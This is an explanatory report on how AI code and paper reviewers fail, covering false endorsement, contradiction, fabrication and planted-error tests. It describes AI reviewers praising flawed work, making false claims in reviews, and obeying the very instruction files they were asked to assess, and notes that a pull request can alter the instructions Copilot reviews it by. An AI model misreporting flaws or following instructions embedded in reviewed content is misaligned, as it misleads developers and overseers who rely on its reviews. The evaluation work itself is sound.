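# Failure modes of AI reviewers: false endorsement, contradiction and fabrication

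## What AI reviewers do and what counts as an error

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges or comments on work by a person or another model, such as a code change, a document or a research paper. Software teams and scientific conferences have long used human reviewers, and AI reviewers mostly work alongside them. Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer can miss a flaw or object to something correct. It can also praise a flaw or support its opinion with a made-up fact, and a reader who trusts such a review may be worse off than with no review.

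AI review is already widespread. On GitHub, where many software teams keep their code, a developer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and someone reviews it before the team merges it. By March 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In science, the first full-scale trial took place at AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference held in 2026. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one AI review, labelled as such. Together, the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. At that volume, serious mistakes in 1% of reviews would affect about 230 papers.

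### Inputs, outputs and tools

The simplest AI reviewer reads a text and answers with one word. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement, yes or no. In two longer versions of the prompt, they also asked for an explanation, and in one of these for a corrected function too. Each judgment came from a single model call, and the model could not run the function.

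Commercial reviewers return much more than that. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads a pull request and writes an overview comment along with comments on the code. Each comment on the code has a severity label of high, medium or low and, where possible, a suggested replacement that the developer can accept with a couple of clicks. Copilot also reads instruction files in the repository (the project's collection of code and documents), where a team can set out its standards. It takes those files from the branch that contains the proposed change, so a pull request can alter the instructions Copilot uses to review it.

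The AAAI-26 system took a paper as a PDF and wrote a report with a synopsis, a summary, detailed strengths and weaknesses, and references. Its designers left out any score or recommendation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) used a narrower format for its 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with at most five criticisms per paper, each consisting of one claim and the quotations that support it.

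Unlike a single model call, an agent can act before it answers. It opens a file, searches or runs a program, reads the result and picks the next step, often many times over. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested as reviewers could open the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and submitted code, run terminal commands and search the web, with the publishers' sites blocked so that they could not find the published paper or its human reviews. Copilot also works as an agent, running in a temporary development environment where it can explore the rest of the repository. The AAAI-26 system was somewhere between a single call and an agent. It went through a fixed series of stages, using a Python interpreter to check a paper's evaluations and correctness and a web search to judge its significance, and then criticized and revised its own draft. Vendors have also begun to combine agents. *GitHub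 Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Max tier of Copilot in which eight agents examine one change and the product merges their findings into a single review.

A single call that comments on a function from another file has to guess what that function does, whereas an agent with tools can open the file. But the agent may not use that access well. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gave three coding agents full repositories and had them review changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Nearly a third of the reviews by one agent, Codex (141 of 446), were under 600 characters and dismissed the change in a sentence, without engaging with the content of the instructions.

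### The possible outcomes

To classify an error, a tester has to know whether the work is sound on a given point and what the reviewer did about that point. The reviewer can object, approve, abstain (say that it cannot judge) or stay silent.

| The reviewer… | The work is flawed on this point | The work is sound on this point |
|---|---|---|
| objects | Flaw detected, provided that the objection names the real flaw | **False alarm** if it reports a problem that does not exist; **contradiction** if it rejects the work or recommends the opposite of a right decision |
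| approves | **False endorsement**, which is also a missed flaw | Correct approval |
| abstains | Flaw unreported, but openly left for someone else to judge | No judgment; someone else has to look |
| is silent | **Missed flaw** | No error, but no assurance either |

False alarm and contradiction fall in the same cell and often occur together. Suppose a team has decided, for good reasons, to store all times in UTC. A reviewer raises a false alarm if it reports that the time conversion can crash when it can't. It contradicts a right decision if it advises the team to go back to local times, even if it reports no bug. A reviewer that rejects the change because of the imaginary crash does both.

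A flaw counts as missed whether the reviewer praised it or never mentioned it, but praise also gives the person reading the review a reason to stop looking. Yang and colleagues saw both kinds of miss, and hand-checked one case each of false endorsement, contradiction and fabrication.

When an AI review contains no comments, the developer cannot tell from it how closely the model looked at the code. In Visual Studio, a program for writing code, such a review ends with a message that Copilot did not comment on any files. GitHub's figures show that reviews without comments are common. Even when AI reviewers comment, they do not always judge the change. Of the AI comments that Yang and colleagues classified in real pull requests, 39.5% only walked through or summarized the change. A hurried reader could easily mistake such a summary for approval.

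The difference between silence and approval matters more now that every Copilot review assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub introduced this feature in September (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A review with no comments and a positive assessment therefore endorses the whole change, and that endorsement is false if the change contains a bug. The assessment alone doesn't affect merging, but administrators can turn on a separate setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval toward the repository's required approvals, just like a colleague's.

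Fabrication has no cell of its own because a reviewer can make false claims whatever its verdict. For example, a reviewer might correctly reject a function that skips the last item of every list, but wrongly explain that the function will crash on an empty list. A tester who looks only at the rejection would count this as a success, while the developer would add a needless check for empty lists and leave the real bug in place. A reviewer can also fabricate when it approves sound work, for instance by citing tests that do not exist, or when it abstains, by making up an excuse.

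Jin and Chen looked for this problem in both buggy and correct functions. For buggy functions, they used a second model to compare the reviewer's explanation with the known bug and record whether it matched the bug, differed from it or failed to mention it. Correct functions have no bug to compare with, so for those they sorted the models' reasons for rejecting the code. The categories include requirements that the task never stated and runtime errors that the model reported without evidence from the code.

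### Verdicts and single comments

The reviewer of the list function reached the right verdict but made an incorrect comment. A verdict-level error is a wrong overall judgment, such as approving code that fails its requirement or recommending that a sound paper be rejected. A comment-level error is a false statement or bad recommendation in a single comment, or a failure to comment on a particular flaw.

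Which of these errors can occur depends on what the reviewer returns. Jin and Chen's shortest prompt produced only verdicts. The AAAI-26 reviews contained no verdicts, so their errors are all in the individual points. A Copilot review now has both a verdict and individual points, which can contradict each other. Jin and Chen looked for this kind of contradiction in the answers to their longer prompts, where a "no" might come with an explanation of why the code was correct, or a "yes" with an explanation of what was wrong with it.

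Verdicts are easier to score than criticisms, and Kim and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations of AI paper reviewers checked only whether the model's score or accept-or-reject decision matched the human one. This approach has two problems. First, human verdicts are unstable. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. An AI reviewer that disagrees with one committee may still agree with the other. Second, two reviews can make the same recommendation without sharing any of the criticisms, which a paper's authors have to respond to.

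Kim and colleagues therefore evaluated each criticism of a specific aspect of a paper separately. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct in 85.8% of cases, so a difference of a few points between two reviewers should be interpreted with some caution. Still, unlike comparing verdicts, rating individual criticisms can reveal a fabricated reason behind a correct verdict.

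### Detection rate, precision and "false positives"

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of known flaws that the reviewer reports. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that meet a stated standard, such as being correct. Suppose a tester puts ten errors into a document and the reviewer leaves eight comments. Four identify planted errors, one identifies a real mistake the tester had not noticed, and three describe problems that do not exist. The detection rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and precision is 5 out of 8, or about 63%. A tester who credited only the planted errors would wrongly report precision as 50%. The six unreported errors lower the detection rate equally whether the reviewer praised them, abstained or said nothing about them, so false endorsements and abstentions need separate counts.

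A reviewer's detection rate and false alarm rate each mean little without the other. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error but also raise many false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the 71 catches may have come with a handful of mistaken comments or with hundreds, all of which an author would have to work through.

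Detection rates also depend on the list of flaws. The best of the three agents that Yang and colleagues tested recovered 75 of 1,912 concerns, or 3.9%. Human reviewers had raised these concerns in real projects, whereas Litvak's list consists of flaws deliberately introduced into finished papers. Some of the concerns were about whether a rule was worth having at all, and an agent earned credit only if it raised the same concern in the same direction. Comparing the 3.9% with Litvak's 71% therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers are better at reviewing psychology papers than instruction files. The low rate is evidence against using the agents as substitutes for those human reviewers, but it is only weak evidence of how many plain mistakes they would find.

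Precision also depends on the standard. In the ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, 86.2% of the criticisms from a reviewing agent based on GPT-5.2 were correct, on average across papers, compared with 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. When a criticism also had to be significant and well supported, the agent scored higher for the same reviews, at 60.0% compared with 48.2% for the human. Reports of precision should therefore state the criteria a comment had to meet.

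The term "false positive" causes worse confusion, because papers use it for opposite errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review a clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. It used the clean copy to assess false positives, which in that study are false alarms about problems in the paper. Jin and Chen use "positive" to mean that the model judged the code to meet its requirement. Their false positive is a false endorsement, where the model accepts buggy code, and their false negative is correct code that the model rejects.

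The difference can reverse how a result is read. Jin and Chen report that GPT-4o, given the yes-or-no prompt on one set of programming tasks, had a false positive rate of 2.4% and a false negative rate of 26.2%. It accepted 4 buggy functions and rejected 43 correct ones. A reader used to the other convention would conclude that it rarely rejected correct code but missed about a quarter of the bugs.

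## Sorting a reviewer's mistakes into types

To tell whether a reviewer ignored a flaw or praised it, someone has to read what it wrote about that flaw. Yang and colleagues checked three cases by hand, each with a different label. One label is wrong, and another is doubtful.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md contain rules in ordinary prose, for example which commands a coding agent should run. Compilers and test suites can reject faulty code, but they can't show that a prose rule is false, outdated or unnecessary, so review is the main protection against bad rules.

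### The instruction-file study

The researchers searched an April 2026 snapshot of public code for changes to instruction files in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They found 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 repositories. Reviewers, human or AI, raised a real concern about the instruction file in only 792 of the pull requests (27.6%).

Coders sorted the concerns into 16 types without seeing who had written each comment. Human and AI reviewers focused on different things. Spelling, formatting and layout came up in 19.0% of AI comments and 2.8% of human ones, and missing content came up in 5.4% of AI comments and 24.6% of human ones. The AI reviews came from real projects, where perhaps nobody had asked for a thorough review of the instruction file, so the researchers also ran a test.

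The researchers started from the concerns humans had raised. For each one, two coders checked whether the author later changed the text, how people replied and whether the claim was true, and 25 concerns failed. Three agents then reviewed 446 of the pull requests: OpenCode running DeepSeek-v4-pro, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent had the pull request's title and description and the full repository as it stood at the original review. The researchers turned off web access and cut back the version history so that the agents could not look up what happened next.

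Two people compared the AI reviews with the 1,912 human concerns about these pull requests. They had to quote a passage from the AI review to support each match. The passage could word the concern differently or propose another fix, but praise and neutral description did not count. The table gives the results for nine of the 16 types.

| Type of concern | Human concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
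|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated content | 69 | 5 (7.2%) | 4 (5.8%) | 4 (5.8%) |
| Command, path or link that does not work | 134 | 6 (4.5%) | 9 (6.7%) | 9 (6.7%) |
| Conflict with another rule or file | 111 | 8 (7.2%) | 2 (1.8%) | 0 |
| Factual error | 199 | 8 (4.0%) | 10 (5.0%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| Something missing | 648 | 27 (4.2%) | 22 (3.4%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Rule or file that should not exist | 98 | 5 (5.1%) | 5 (5.1%) | 1 (1.0%) |
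| Spelling, formatting or layout | 76 | 2 (2.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial content | 146 | 0 | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Invented file, command or practice | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 types | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Even combined, the agents found only 132 concerns, or 6.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are better at checking facts than at judging whether a rule is worth having. The table supports this only in part. None of the agents found any invented content, although a search of the repository should expose a missing file. OpenCode and Claude Code also did better than their own averages on concerns about rules that should not exist, which are a matter of judgment. Most of the differences between types amount to only a few concerns, and each agent reviewed each pull request only once, so the ranking of types could easily change in a second run.

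### Silence or active error

Yang and colleagues write that a "non-trivial share" of the misses were active errors, but they give no number. Their matching rule scored every kind of miss the same, so it could not count active errors separately. The three agents had 5,574 misses in total, and the three published cases are illustrations that can't be used to estimate a rate.

In a pull request to azure-sdk-for-go, Microsoft's Go library for its Azure cloud service, OpenCode praised the folder structure in an instruction file that referred to a directory that did not exist. In NVIDIA's NeMo Curator project, Codex advised against two choices that the author had made explicitly. In azure-sdk-for-java, the Java counterpart, Codex and Claude Code both told the author to replace a version number that a human had confirmed. The study calls the first mistake false affirmation (false endorsement in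 this report), the second contradiction and the third fabrication.

In the Java case, the human had found the line correct, so the agents had no flaw to miss, and their objection could not have lowered the detection rate even if it was wrong. A tester who wants rates for active errors therefore needs a different total for each type. The tester divides false endorsements by the number of known flaws, contradictions by the number of sound decisions the reviewer had a chance to oppose, and fabrications by the number of factual claims the reviewer made.

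Instruction files may also produce more false endorsements than other documents. A coding agent loads a repository's instruction files, including the one under review, as instructions to itself. Yang and colleagues report several cases in which the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. An agent reviewing a research paper does not normally treat the paper as instructions, so a rate measured on instruction files might not apply to papers.

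### Java 25 and the reference date

Codex and Claude Code objected to a line that treated Java 21 as the current long-term-support (LTS) version, which gets years of fixes instead of about six months. Both agents gave Java 25 as the latest LTS version. Yang and colleagues describe this as two model families converging on the same invented version.

But Java 25 does exist. Oracle's Java support roadmap lists Java 21 as the LTS release of September 2023 and Java 25 as the LTS release of September 2025 (Oracle, 2026). The release notes date Java 25 to September 16 (Oracle, 2025). By the end of that year, Microsoft (2025), which owns the repository, was also calling Java 25 the newest LTS release.

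Whether the agents were right depends on when they made the claim. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, and this one is number 44735. Number 40598 dates from June 12, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Pull requests* page for the project. NewReleases' *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-java azure-cosmos_4.69.0* (2025) shows that a release of May 14, 2025 already included number 45290. Number 44735 must therefore have been opened between those dates, at least four months before Java 25 came out, so the human was right to confirm Java 21. The agents, however, reviewed the change in April 2026 or later, since the study's pull requests come from a snapshot taken that month. By then Java 25 had been the latest LTS version for at least half a year.

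The claim was therefore true when the agents made it, and "fabrication" is the wrong label. The case also doesn't support the study's conclusion that the agents were guessing instead of recalling. Two models from different companies would likely name the same version if both had learned it in training. They could also have correctly inferred it from Oracle's practice of making every second September release an LTS version, which wouldn't be fabrication either.

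The advice was still wrong for the repository as the agents saw it, because in early 2025 the author could not have updated the file to name a version that Oracle had yet to release. The line the agents contradicted was correct at the time of the pull request but outdated by the time of their review. The study does not list the pull request's date among the things it gave the agents. A careful agent might have worked out the approximate date from the files in the repository, but the test design was partly at fault.

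A wrong reference date can also hide a real flaw. Yang and colleagues mention a rule in another project that required agents to build with a version of Go that did not exist yet. Once that version comes out, a reviewer with up-to-date knowledge has no reason to object. A tester who judges the rule by the date of the pull request would then record a missed flaw, although the rule works by the time the reviewer reads it.

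Lines about the "current" version of something are especially prone to this problem. A copy of Microsoft's *AGENTS.md* for the Java library calls for testing up to the latest LTS version, "currently Java 21", while the project's web page, Microsoft's *Azure SDK for Java*, lists the latest LTS version as Java 17. Both lines were out of date after September 2025, so a reviewer that flagged either one after that would be right, and might use almost the same words as Codex and Claude Code.

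Every judgment therefore needs a reference date, so that the tester can decide what was true on that day. For a test on old pull requests, the simplest solution is to tell the reviewer what date to assume and score its claims as of that date. If the reviewer then recommends a version released later, it has made a real error. If the test has already run without a stated date, the tester can judge each time-dependent claim twice, as of the pull request's date and as of the review's date, and report separately the claims for which the answers differ.

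In daily use, an AI usually reviews a change soon after the author submits it, so the submission and review dates are nearly the same. The more likely problem is that the model's knowledge is out of date. A model whose training data ended before September 2025 might flag Java 25 as nonexistent, which would be a false alarm whichever date is used as the reference.

### An author's choice of scope

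NeMo Curator is software that prepares training data for AI models. In pull request 982, the author had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and, for the time being, to ignore GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Codex recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding the package index for GPU installation. Yang and colleagues count this as a contradiction because Codex advised the opposite of what the author had decided.

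But a contradiction also requires that the decision was right, and the evidence for that is weak. Codex's advice was consistent with what the product supported. NVIDIA's *Production Deployment Requirements* for an earlier release list Python 3.10, 3.11 and 3.12, and NVIDIA removed support for 3.10 only in release 26.07, after the period the study covers. The project's description calls the software GPU-accelerated, and NVIDIA's quick-start instructions install a GPU version.

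That doesn't make the author wrong. An instruction file for coding agents doesn't have to cover every setup that customers use, and a short file about one Python version is easier to keep correct. Both options were workable, and the author was entitled to choose. Human reviewers also disagree with authors, and with each other, about such choices.

The case would be a contradiction if Codex's advice had broken something or violated a requirement of the project. If the author had stated the decision in the pull request's description, which Codex could read, reopening the question without a new reason would be a different kind of fault. If the author explained the decision only later, in the discussion, Codex could not have known it. Yang and colleagues do not say where the author stated it. The published evidence fits the label "scope disagreement" better than "contradiction".

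Scope disagreements are worth counting, but separately from errors. An unwanted comment takes time to dismiss even when it only expresses a preference, so a team may well want fewer of them. But a team that counts scope disagreements as errors will favor reviewers that accept whatever the author has decided, including bad decisions, and false endorsements would probably increase.

### A coding procedure

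All three cases become easier to classify if the coder, the person who labels the reviewer's comments, writes down the facts before choosing a label. For each point in the work, the coder makes four entries:

1. **What the human decided.** Copy the statement and note who made it, when and where. An author's choice of scope and a reviewer's factual correction need different evidence.
2. **Whether the decision was right, and as of when.** Enter "right", "wrong", "matter of choice" or "unclear", with the evidence and the reference date.
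3. **What the AI reviewer said on that exact point.** Copy the passage and record whether the reviewer objected, approved or abstained. If there is no such passage, enter "silent". General praise for the whole change counts as an endorsement of the change, but not of each line in it.
4. **Whether its stated facts hold.** List each factual claim separately and check it as of the reference date. If the review took place much later, check it as of that date too.

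The coder should complete the first two entries before reading the AI review, because a confident comment could influence their judgment of who was right. For factual points, the evidence in the second entry should come from a direct check where possible. Yang and colleagues instead ranked the author's later behavior as the strongest evidence and factual truth as the weakest, but an author may change a correct line just to satisfy an insistent reviewer. Yang and colleagues also found that authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed. They acknowledge that this finding has the same weakness, because they had used the authors' actions to help decide which concerns were valid.

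The entries then determine the label. False endorsement and contradiction keep their usual meanings, and an objection to a matter of choice is a scope disagreement. A claim counts as a fabrication only if it is false on both dates and has no support in the reviewer's sources. If it is true on only one of the dates, the coder records a date mismatch instead. One comment can receive two labels. The coder can add more detailed categories afterwards, such as those experts have drawn up for weaknesses in AI reviews.

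Two people should code at least part of the sample independently. In the instruction-file study, coders agreed closely on whether a comment raised any concern (a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on the type of concern, with an average kappa of 0.72.

The Go case is a good test of the procedure because its label depends on details. The first entry is the human's decision, an objection that the instruction file referred to a `services/` directory not in the repository.

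For the second entry, the coder has to find out whether the directory was there at the time. A November 2024 copy of the repository for Microsoft's *Azure SDK for Go* has no top-level `services/` directory. The copy already includes pull request 23790, so pull request 25394, the one in question, came later. The human was right as of that date. However, the directory had once existed. Debian, a Linux distribution that keeps copies of the software it packages, has a release of the library with a full `services/` directory, and in an older description Microsoft directed readers there for previous packages. Yang and colleagues put the concern in their category for invented content, which they define as things that never existed in the project, although the reference was outdated. That category has only 38 concerns, so a few such cases would noticeably change what the agents' score of zero means.

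The third entry is OpenCode's comment, which listed "Correct folder structure" among the file's strengths because it used `sdk/` and not the legacy `services/` directory. The comment expresses approval and mentions the same directory as the human's objection. For the fourth entry, the comment's facts are correct. Microsoft keeps the current packages in `sdk/` and describes the `services/` packages as deprecated, so the comment is not a fabrication.

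Whether OpenCode approved the flaw itself still depends on the wording of the instruction file, which Yang and colleagues do not quote. If the file said that older packages were in `services/`, it sent agents to a directory that no longer existed, and OpenCode's praise was a false endorsement. If it only told agents to put new code in `sdk/` and not in `services/`, the instruction was harmless and the praise was mostly deserved. Yang and colleagues checked the case by hand and concluded that OpenCode had praised the file on the point where it was wrong. A coder can therefore enter "false endorsement" for now, but should add the line from the instruction file before counting the case toward a rate.

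## Testing whether the reviewer approves flawed work

OpenCode's comment on the Go library was hard to classify because Yang and colleagues did not publish the line it praised. Testers avoid this problem by planting the flaw in the work themselves. They then know what the flaw is, where it is and how serious it is, and can compare that with the review.

### Planting the errors

The tester starts with good work that is newer than the reviewer model's training data, because a model that has already read the original might recognize an altered number without checking anything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) from one day in April 2026 and one in July, both later than the training data of every model in the test. New preprints may well contain mistakes of their own, so *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers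 that a machine-learning conference had accepted and that first appeared online after January 2025.

Next, the tester inserts errors of known type and severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* covers errors in citations, numbers and mathematics, as well as general issues such as a conclusion that contradicts the methods. Each type has subtle, clear and blatant versions. For numbers, a subtle error is an abstract that gives 0.35 where the body of the paper has 0.34. A clear error is a claim that a 200-fold speed-up cuts a 13-hour computation to 6 minutes, when the correct figure is about 4. A blatant error is an abstract that reports 140 dwarf galaxies when the paper studies 14.

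In both studies, a language model wrote the errors. A program can confirm that the edit changed the right passage and that the document still compiles, but not that the new text is wrong. People checked 118 of the *FLAWS* edits and judged 110 to be valid errors. The other eight only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. A reviewer that rightly ignores such an edit is scored as missing a flaw, so in a small test a person should read every planted error.

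Too many errors in one document would also make the test unrealistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* spreads twelve errors per paper over three copies, with one error of each type in each copy.

Besides the clean copy for counting false alarms, a copy with harmless edits is a useful control. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made copies with edits such as British spelling or a different layout. Reviews of the original and of a harmlessly edited copy shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, depending on the system. A tester who compares just one review of the clean copy with one of the flawed copy could easily mistake this variation for a reaction to the error.

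Then someone matches the reviewer's comments to the planted errors, preferably without knowing which system wrote which review. A comment counts only if it identifies the planted error, so a complaint about something else in the same paragraph doesn't count.

Finally, for each planted error that the reviewer did not report, the tester checks the review for any comment on that point and records praise, abstention and silence separately. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, *FLAWS* and Litvak's psychology test skip this step and count only detections. Their miss rates are therefore an upper limit on how often a reviewer praised a planted error, and the true rate could be far lower.

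A review can also repeat the error as if it were a fact. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, and had three Claude models of different sizes review the altered papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. Nguyen and Bagci take this to mean that the models saw the errors, but they counted a number wherever it appeared in the summary, the weaknesses or the questions, so a wrong accuracy repeated in the summary as the paper's result would be counted too. The tester has to read the sentence around each number to tell whether the reviewer noticed the error or accepted it.

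The same experiment shows why the verdict needs a separate entry. The five wrong numbers lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For the two smaller models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Nguyen and Bagci also removed the experiments section and every table from each paper. The largest model, Opus 5.5, lowered its score by about 6 points, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, did not lower it at all. Whatever comments it makes, a reviewer can apparently give a good score to a paper with no evidence.

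### Twelve reviewers on 30 preprints

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports the most detailed planted-error test so far, with 177 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 180 in 15 machine-learning preprints. Six of the twelve reviewers were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a short and a long prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. The long one had 5,946 words of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, also reviewed the papers with both prompts. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, divides the work among specialist agents that use models from three companies.

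The table shows the detection rates, and the share of each reviewer's flags on clean copies that were clearly false.

| Reviewer and prompt | Errors detected, astrophysics | Errors detected, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
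| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, short | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, long | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The remaining three were public reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which read only the astrophysics papers and only their first 15 pages, detected 40.7% of the errors. Two small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, detected less than 3% of errors in either field, although their developers had trained them for reviewing.

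With only 15 papers per field, most of these rates are uncertain by 5 to 9 points either way. Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt is statistically significant in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning is not. The researchers built both Skepthical and the test, and the test's four error types match Skepthical's four modules. They froze Skepthical before the astrophysics papers appeared, so it wasn't tuned on those papers, but the test may still suit its design.

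Some kinds of error were much harder to find than others. This table gives the average detection rates across all reviewers except the two small open models.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
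| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

In astrophysics, the reviewers missed three quarters of even the blatant citation errors, such as a reversed conclusion. Among general issues, they found subtle errors more easily than clear ones. The subtle errors were mostly cosmetic, such as "affect" in place of "effect", which a model can spot without understanding the paper. The clear ones included invented evidence and methods that did not match the results. Pooling all severities therefore gives a reviewer as much credit for catching a spelling mistake as for catching a fabricated check.

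#### Prompts and tools

The long prompt raised detection for every model in both fields, though by less than a point for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics. To test whether the models needed detailed instructions or just a reminder of what to look for, the researchers tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error with a brief example of each. For the single calls, this prompt raised detection over the short prompt by 8 to 16 points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 points in machine learning. But in astrophysics, 17% to 27% of its flags on clean copies were false, compared with 3% to 6% for the long prompt. Most of the extra false flags were about mathematics.

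Access to tools did not by itself improve error detection. With the short prompt, Claude Code detected fewer errors than a single call to the same model, because it just read the paper and answered. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers. Its detection rate was 12 points higher than the single call's for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors. But it never opened a cited paper, even though it could have. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers it checks, and it detected 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system detected more than 26.7%.

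Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where it detected 53.3% of the citation errors. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each detected 57.8% in a single call with no access to the cited papers, probably because they know the machine-learning literature well. More of the planted errors in that field were also ones that a knowledgeable reader could reject from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. The astrophysics result is probably the better guide for a document that cites a company's internal rules, which no model has seen in training. For such a document, the tester should make the reviewer open the source and should check the log to confirm that it did.

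#### False alarms on the clean copies

The false-alarm rates in the first table are percentages of flags, not of papers. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and 2.8% of them, or three flags, were false alarms. If the three were in different papers, one clean paper in five received a false alarm.

The share of flags that are false can also rise when the number of false alarms falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, 9 of them false. The share rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because the long prompt had removed many harmless and correct comments. Testers should report the number of false alarms per document as well as the share.

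Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. The adjudicators judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags on general issues. A team that wants fewer false alarms could start by having a person or a program recheck the flags about mathematics.

The adjudicators were themselves mostly language models. Three models voted on whether a review had found a planted error, and 93.5% of the first votes were unanimous. One of the researchers judged every decision for a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's votes, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

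The false-alarm figures have less support. The adjudicating models agreed only moderately on whether a general comment was false, real or ambiguous, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for detections. No human checked these decisions. The count also excludes comments the models found ambiguous, as well as the reviewer's low-confidence points, which another model had already filtered out. An author has to read those too, so the table understates the practical burden.

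### Omissions and faulty logic

Planted errors are typically wrong statements, but real authors also leave things out. Litvak began with a list of 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, but the first set of errors was too easy for current models. The harder set included deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the 100 errors, while the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught only 30. All the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

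All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, the public plan that researchers file before collecting data. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. To notice the gap, a reviewer needs a list of what such a paper should contain, which a team that cares about omissions can supply.

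The more successful systems generally wrote more comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 on the ten papers, while Reviewer3 made 125. Without a count of false alarms, nobody knows how many of the additional comments were correct. A language model matched the comments to errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the matches. Litvak chose the papers from a public archive for their license and file format, not their date, so some models may have been trained on the originals.

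Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar best result, 71.6%, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which used papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. They obtained it with GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a Chicago laboratory. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage and checks each new passage against a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. The same model detected 59.8% of the errors when given a single prompt for the whole paper. The system improved detection most for errors in prose. In one comparison, detection of faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% to 68.4%, presumably because such errors can often be noticed only by comparison with a claim many pages earlier.

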